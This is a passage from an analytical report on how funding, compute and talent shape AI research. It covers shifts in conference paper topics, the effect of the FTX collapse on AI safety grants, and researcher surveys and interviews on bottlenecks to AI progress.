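| Diffusion models, used to generate images | 128 (2022) | 2,101 | 1.5% to 11% |
| Reinforcement learning | 138 (2017) | 1,202 | 6% to 6% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 13 (2023) | 100 | 0.1% to 0.5% |

Other researchers categorise papers differently but also find a rapid shift. Hao and colleagues classify 2% of 2022 papers at eight conferences as foundation model research, rising to 10% in 2023 and 35% in 2024. *Vision Language Models* (2025) finds that a large fraction of computer vision and machine learning papers now deal with generating content or with models that combine images and text, though traditional work on recognising objects and scenes remains active.

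Researchers are also changing where they publish. Until 2020, active language-processing researchers published about 80% of their work on the subject at specialist conferences. By 2025 this had fallen to 63%, while the share at general machine learning conferences had risen to 31%, according to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026). The study by Chen and colleagues counts only papers from specialist conferences, so it misses a growing part of the field, possibly including some of the most compute-heavy papers.

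Khanbayov and Kurban don't try to determine whether investors' money caused the shift to language models. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 impressed researchers and investors at the same time, so papers and funding would have risen together even if neither had affected the other. Myers found that it takes a lot of money to get medical researchers to change subject, so the speed of the shift in AI suggests either that the models' results attracted researchers more than grants did, or that AI researchers can switch for much less money.

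### Whether the boom crowds out basic research

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that the dominance of one kind of language model slows progress. Shared tools and benchmarks make it easy for everyone to work on the same design, so fewer people look for a better one. The paper also argues that these models are unreliable on long tasks because their errors build up. So far, the length of the tasks that AI can complete has still grown rapidly, but a design can keep improving for years without being the best one available.

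Economic theory gives the worry some support. Klinger and colleagues cite models in which researchers put too much effort into the leading technology and too little into alternatives. Neural networks were once such an alternative. If the leading technology later runs into problems, everyone benefits from having an alternative, but the people who kept working on it get only a small share of that benefit.

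The paper counts show less crowding out than this theory might suggest. From 2022 to 2025, the five conferences in Khanbayov and Kurban's data grew from 8,733 papers to 19,800. The number of papers on subjects other than language models and diffusion models grew by at least 60%. Some of these papers are probably about language models but use other terms, such as "agents" or "reasoning", so this figure overstates the growth of unrelated work. But many older subjects seem to have kept up. Federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on many separate devices, peaked at 2.5 times its 2022 level, while the conferences as a whole grew about 2.3-fold.

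Some small subjects have stopped growing or have shrunk. At the main language-processing conference, ACL, the number of papers on machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and has been roughly flat since 2022. Work has also levelled off or declined on tasks such as correcting grammar and deciding which meaning of a word a writer intended. General-purpose language models now do many of these tasks well, so a decline doesn't always mean researchers have abandoned an unsolved problem.

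Additional compute can also broaden research if researchers decide how to use it, as XSEDE's users did. A sudden increase in funding may therefore affect the variety of research differently depending on whether it provides general support or funds one approach.

The boom has probably reduced the share of AI research on subjects other than language models without reducing the amount in most of them. Paper counts are an especially poor test for basic research, because a keyword doesn't show whether a paper investigates a fundamental question or improves a product. Paper counts also give every paper the same weight. If the most talented researchers move to language models and less experienced ones replace them, other subjects could suffer even while their paper counts grow.

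Funders also cannot easily predict which neglected subjects will become important. Khanbayov and Kurban tested a set of early warning signs, such as fast growth at several conferences, on 223 topics from 2022. The test flagged 71 topics, but only 19 of those at least tripled by 2025. Another 11 topics at least tripled without being flagged, including interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside.

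### Funding shocks in AI safety research

Funding for AI safety research, which tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, rose suddenly and then fell suddenly in 2022. In February the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund, a charitable programme with AI safety among its main causes. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the summer it had committed about $130 million across all its causes. In November FTX went bankrupt, and the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

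Even groups that had already received money from FTX couldn't be sure of keeping it, because a bankrupt company's creditors can sometimes recover recent payments. FTX's bankruptcy managers sought information about $6.5 million that the company had paid to the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit.

Anthropic was much safer than the charities that depended on grants when FTX collapsed. FTX had invested $500 million in the company in 2022 in exchange for shares. The bankruptcy managers sold those shares to other investors for about $1.3 billion in 2024, and Anthropic kept the original cash.

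FTX's bankruptcy was unrelated to the quality of anyone's safety research, so it is closer to a natural experiment than most funding cuts. A good study would compare groups that had received their grants by November with similar groups that were still waiting. It would have to account for the other funding that groups may have found, as scientists who miss out on NIH grants can. Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder of AI safety research, invited affected groups to apply for its grants.

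Funding for AI safety later grew again, with more of it coming from governments. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical safety research, and that July the institute launched a £15 million fund for outside researchers.

The effect on research is hard to see in the publication record. Khanbayov and Kurban's clearest safety-related topic is mechanistic interpretability, the study of the step-by-step procedures inside a neural network. It grew from 13 papers in 2023 to 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. There were so few papers at the start that a loss caused by FTX's collapse couldn't be seen in the counts. Little of the 2025 increase could have come from that year's new grants, because researchers had to submit most of the papers before the money could have paid for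 any work.

A more likely explanation is that investment in language models also created work for safety researchers. Companies released powerful models whose internals outsiders could study, and the models' wide use made understanding them more urgent. Much of this work doesn't require training a large model, so universities can take part. Other new topics, including video generation, grew just as fast in 2025, which suggests that interpretability benefited from the general boom as well as from safety funding.

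Conference papers also cover only part of safety research, because safety researchers often publish on online forums or company websites. Some mechanistic interpretability work has more to do with scientific curiosity or product reliability than with preventing disasters. To measure what safety funding achieves, researchers would have to follow the people who applied for it, including those who were turned down and those whose promised grants never arrived.

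## What AI researchers say limits their work

Asking researchers what limits their work can show what they would have done with more or fewer resources, which publication counts don't show. Two large surveys of AI researchers found that computing power was one limit among several. In smaller sets of interviews, people at or near frontier labs were more likely to name computing power first.

### Half as much for ten years

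*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had published at leading AI venues the year before. In one question, respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with only half as much of some input. The inputs were researchers' effort, the falling cost of computing, work on training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms.

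Respondents thought AI progress would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen less, and least if researchers' effort or progress in algorithms had been halved. But their estimates were fairly similar for all five inputs, and they thought each had contributed substantially. Individual opinions on each input, including funding, varied widely.

Someone who thinks that half the funding would have meant 24% less progress is assuming an elasticity of 0.4, because 0.5^0.4 is about 0.76. Researchers have used elasticities of 0.2 to 0.67 for AI compute, which correspond to between 13% and 37% less progress.

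Surprisingly many respondents answered 0% or 100%. An answer of 100% means, for example, that AI would have made no progress in ten years with half the funding. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question. These respondents may, for instance, have entered the progress that would have remained instead of the progress lost, in which case 100% means that no progress would have been lost. If one in ten respondents entered 100% instead of 0% for this reason, the average loss would be ten percentage points too high.

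Computing costs may also have ranked first because of how the question was worded. Respondents imagined half as much of each of the other inputs, but for computing they imagined costs falling half as far on a logarithmic scale, which can be a much bigger change. If the price of computing had actually fallen 100-fold, they would have been imagining a tenfold fall, with a dollar at the end of the period buying only a tenth as much compute as it actually did.

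Funding is hard to compare with the other inputs because it pays for most of them. A respondent would expect a large loss from halving funding if they assumed it meant fewer researchers and smaller datasets, but almost none if they assumed those stayed the same.

Half the respondents had also worked in their main area of AI for five years or less, so they hadn't worked in it for the whole decade they were judging. Only 15% of the people contacted took part, and industry researchers were 61% as common among a sample of respondents as among people who didn't respond. Elsewhere in the survey, small changes in wording had large effects. Respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years when asked for a date for each probability, but within 34 years when asked for a probability for each date.

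In their preprint, Grace and colleagues argued that the even spread of answers counts against the common view that cheap computing drives most AI progress. In the 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues moved the question to an appendix that omits this argument. The question can't be used to rank the inputs because of its wording and the odd answers.

### What researchers would buy with more money

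CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and published the results in 2023. More of them named talent than compute as important to a project's success, as a limit on which projects they took on, and as a priority for additional funding. They also turned down projects more often for lack of data than for lack of compute.

Of the questions in these studies, the one about extra funding comes closest to asking about a sudden funding increase. The answers suggest that a typical research group with a sudden grant would be more likely to try to hire people than to get more chips. They don't show that hiring would achieve more than getting chips.

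Researchers who used a lot of compute worried more about being unable to contribute without additional compute, and more often made it their top budget priority. Academics and industry researchers reported similar hardware use and were about equally worried, although academics more often said their needs were growing faster than their access. So researchers' answers seem to depend more on the type of project than on the type of employer.

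CSET concludes that compute can't be an all-purpose way to promote AI progress. It also warns that a large public computing programme might widen existing inequalities if the people best placed to use it are its heaviest users.

Frontier labs now spend many times as much on compute as they did when CSET ran its survey, and language models take up a much larger share of published research. AI agents now write much of the code that researchers used to write themselves. If CSET repeated the survey, more people at frontier labs would probably name compute as a limit on their work. The change might be smaller at universities, where many researchers work with finished models and only a few processors. Talent still matters at the frontier, which is why Meta offered such high pay to researchers from competing labs.

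### Interviews with people from frontier labs

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewer asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that have the same skills and think 30 times as fast, which would multiply the company's labour by 900. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent pace, and the copies run on additional chips.

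Most of the five said the time needed to run experiments would become the main constraint. One said it already was, because there was a backlog of experiments. The researchers estimated that 900 times the labour would make overall progress only two to 20 times as fast.

| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Overall speed-up implied by their estimates | Gain from running experiments at smaller scale |
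|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times for the next 3 years' progress, 3 times for the next 30 years' | 5% |
| 2 | 2–10 times | 3.3 times for 5 years' progress | More than the 1.5–2 times from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 8–11 times, perhaps far more | 20 times for 60 years' progress | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times for 3 years' progress, about 3 times for 10 years' | "Massively" faster, no figure |
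| 5 | No estimate | 3 times for 3 years' progress, 5–10 times for 10 years' | 15–20% |

The last column covers only the experimental part of a project, and the large differences in it probably explain much of the disagreement about the overall pace. If small experiments can replace big ones, a lab with plenty of labour needs much less compute. One interviewee doubted that small experiments are always enough. For example, training a model on human feedback may not improve GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3, so a team that tested the idea only on small models might have dropped it.

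The researchers also disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. Researcher 4 expected it to fade, as economic theory predicts when the easy ideas run out, while Researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow. One interviewee thought a new paradigm would probably emerge within three to ten years and make room for more exploratory work, which abundant labour would speed up considerably.

Even these researchers didn't think compute limited everything. Small experiments often take longer to code than to run. One of the five said that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular use, depends more on talent than on compute. An academic who mostly runs small experiments could agree with them and still tell CSET that people are the bottleneck.

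Forethought found the interviewees through its authors' professional networks and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. The scenario also influences their answers, because if labour becomes almost unlimited, whatever remains scarce will look like the bottleneck.

Answers were more mixed in a larger set of interviews, reported in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, just before the period in which METR thinks the pace of Anthropic's progress doubled. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left them, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. They were asked what might hinder AI from automating AI research. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews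 and data in five.

These counts show only how many people raised a subject, not how much they thought it mattered. Some of the 11 saw compute as an engineering problem that more construction would solve, while others saw a physical barrier to explosive growth. One scientist at a frontier company instead described human time as "a very key constraint on progress". Field coded the interviews alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have counted the same 11.

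Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. This supports the view that talent is the lasting bottleneck. AI has since narrowed the gap, at least on well-defined problems like those in Jaffe and Sherburn's test.

Ten participants thought that limited compute would lead labs to keep their best research models to themselves, since chips used to serve customers can't also be used for research. One former frontier-lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. As labs use more chips to run AI systems that do research, it becomes harder to tell whether a lab is short of compute or talent.

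### Ten times the compute, 2.5 times the effort

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has quantified opinions like these. It assumes that ten times the compute for experiments gives about 2.5 times the research effort, an elasticity of 0.4. By the same estimate, if a lab lost nine tenths of its experiment compute overnight, its algorithmic progress would at first slow to 40% of its previous pace. The estimate is a judgement based on interviews and surveys, not a measurement made by changing a lab's compute.

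The group expects much less from extra staff than from extra compute. It estimates that 100 times as many human coders would only about double research effort, and raises this to triple as a rough allowance for additional researchers. It also expects compute for experiments to grow by a factor of 2 to 3 a year, and staff by a factor of 1.5 to 2. From these figures, it attributes about 70% of the growth in research effort to compute. This share is moderately sensitive to the assumption that ten times the compute gives 2.5 times the effort. If it gave only 1.6 times the effort, compute's share would be a little under 60%.

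This may be compatible with what CSET's respondents said. The AI Futures Project thinks the quality of researchers matters much more than their number, and people who say they need talent may mean one excellent colleague rather than ten average ones. If so, sudden funding will help less than the demand for talent suggests, because a lab can add staff much faster than the number of excellent researchers in the world can grow.

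The group uses its estimate in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate first coding and then the rest of AI research. An earlier version counted only labour as an input to software progress. Adding compute for experiments made the forecast date for a superhuman AI coder about a year later.

The model can also simulate a sudden stop in compute growth. With one team member's settings, it projects that AI will fully automate coding in 2030. If compute for both experiments and training stops growing at the start of 2027, the date moves to 2039. If growth stops at the start of 2029, the delay is only about a year. A lab whose compute stops growing keeps its existing chips, so it loses very little at first and more as it falls further behind its old path.

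Those dates follow from the model's assumptions, so they aren't further evidence that compute matters. The group says only some of the model's parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The model also leaves out the possibility that labs would switch to research that needs less compute, which would reduce the effect of a shortage.

### How one belief can produce different answers

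A researcher could give apparently conflicting answers in these studies without changing their mind. Suppose they accept the research-effort formula from economic theory, with equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. The table shows how much a 1% increase in each input would raise research effort in three situations.

| Situation | 1% more compute | 1% more labour |
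|---|---|---|
| Today's mix of chips and people | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 900 times the labour, same compute | 0.80% | 0.20% |
| Ten times the compute, same staff | 0.39% | 0.61% |

This researcher would tell Grace and colleagues that halving either input would be equally harmful. In Forethought's interview, they would call compute the main bottleneck and expect research effort to rise about tenfold, which is well within the range the five interviewees gave. If their lab then received ten times as many chips, they would start to complain about a shortage of people.

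What researchers say limits their work depends on how their lab spent its last funding increase, as well as on the technology. A lab that has just opened a data centre is likely to say it needs researchers, while one that has just hired heavily is likely to say it needs chips. A funder who surveyed the first lab would be wrong to conclude that chips are unimportant, since the lab may be short of people only because it has so many chips.

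The studies also cover different timescales. CSET's respondents were thinking about particular projects, whereas Grace's had to imagine how ten years of history might have gone differently, and Forethought's interviewees had to imagine a company that doesn't exist yet. A shortage that determines someone's next project may hardly matter over a decade, because a field can train more researchers and build more chip factories in that time.

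### Opinions as evidence of cause

Researchers know things that rarely appear in public records, such as how long experiments wait for chips and which ideas their team abandoned because nobody had time to code them. This makes them a good source on how money might speed up research. They are much less able to estimate by how much, because they have never seen the same lab with a different budget.

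Researchers also see mainly their own projects. A team that gets more chips may finish a year earlier, but the field gains much less than the team does if a competitor was about to make the same discovery. When a successful lab receives more money, its budget grows as its models improve, so even insiders have trouble telling which caused the other.

People can misjudge even their own productivity. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a METR experiment in which people systematically overestimated how much AI assistance helped them. Self-interest may also bias researchers' answers. Frontier labs raise money largely to buy chips. Academics depend on grants, and most of CSET's respondents chose grants when asked what the government could usefully provide.

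Labs could test some of these opinions with little effort. Before a large delivery of chips, managers could ask each team how many more experiments it would run and what it expects to gain from them, then compare the predictions with the results. If a team says it has a backlog, the number of experiments it finishes should jump within weeks of the delivery. If the number barely changes, something other than compute was holding the team back.
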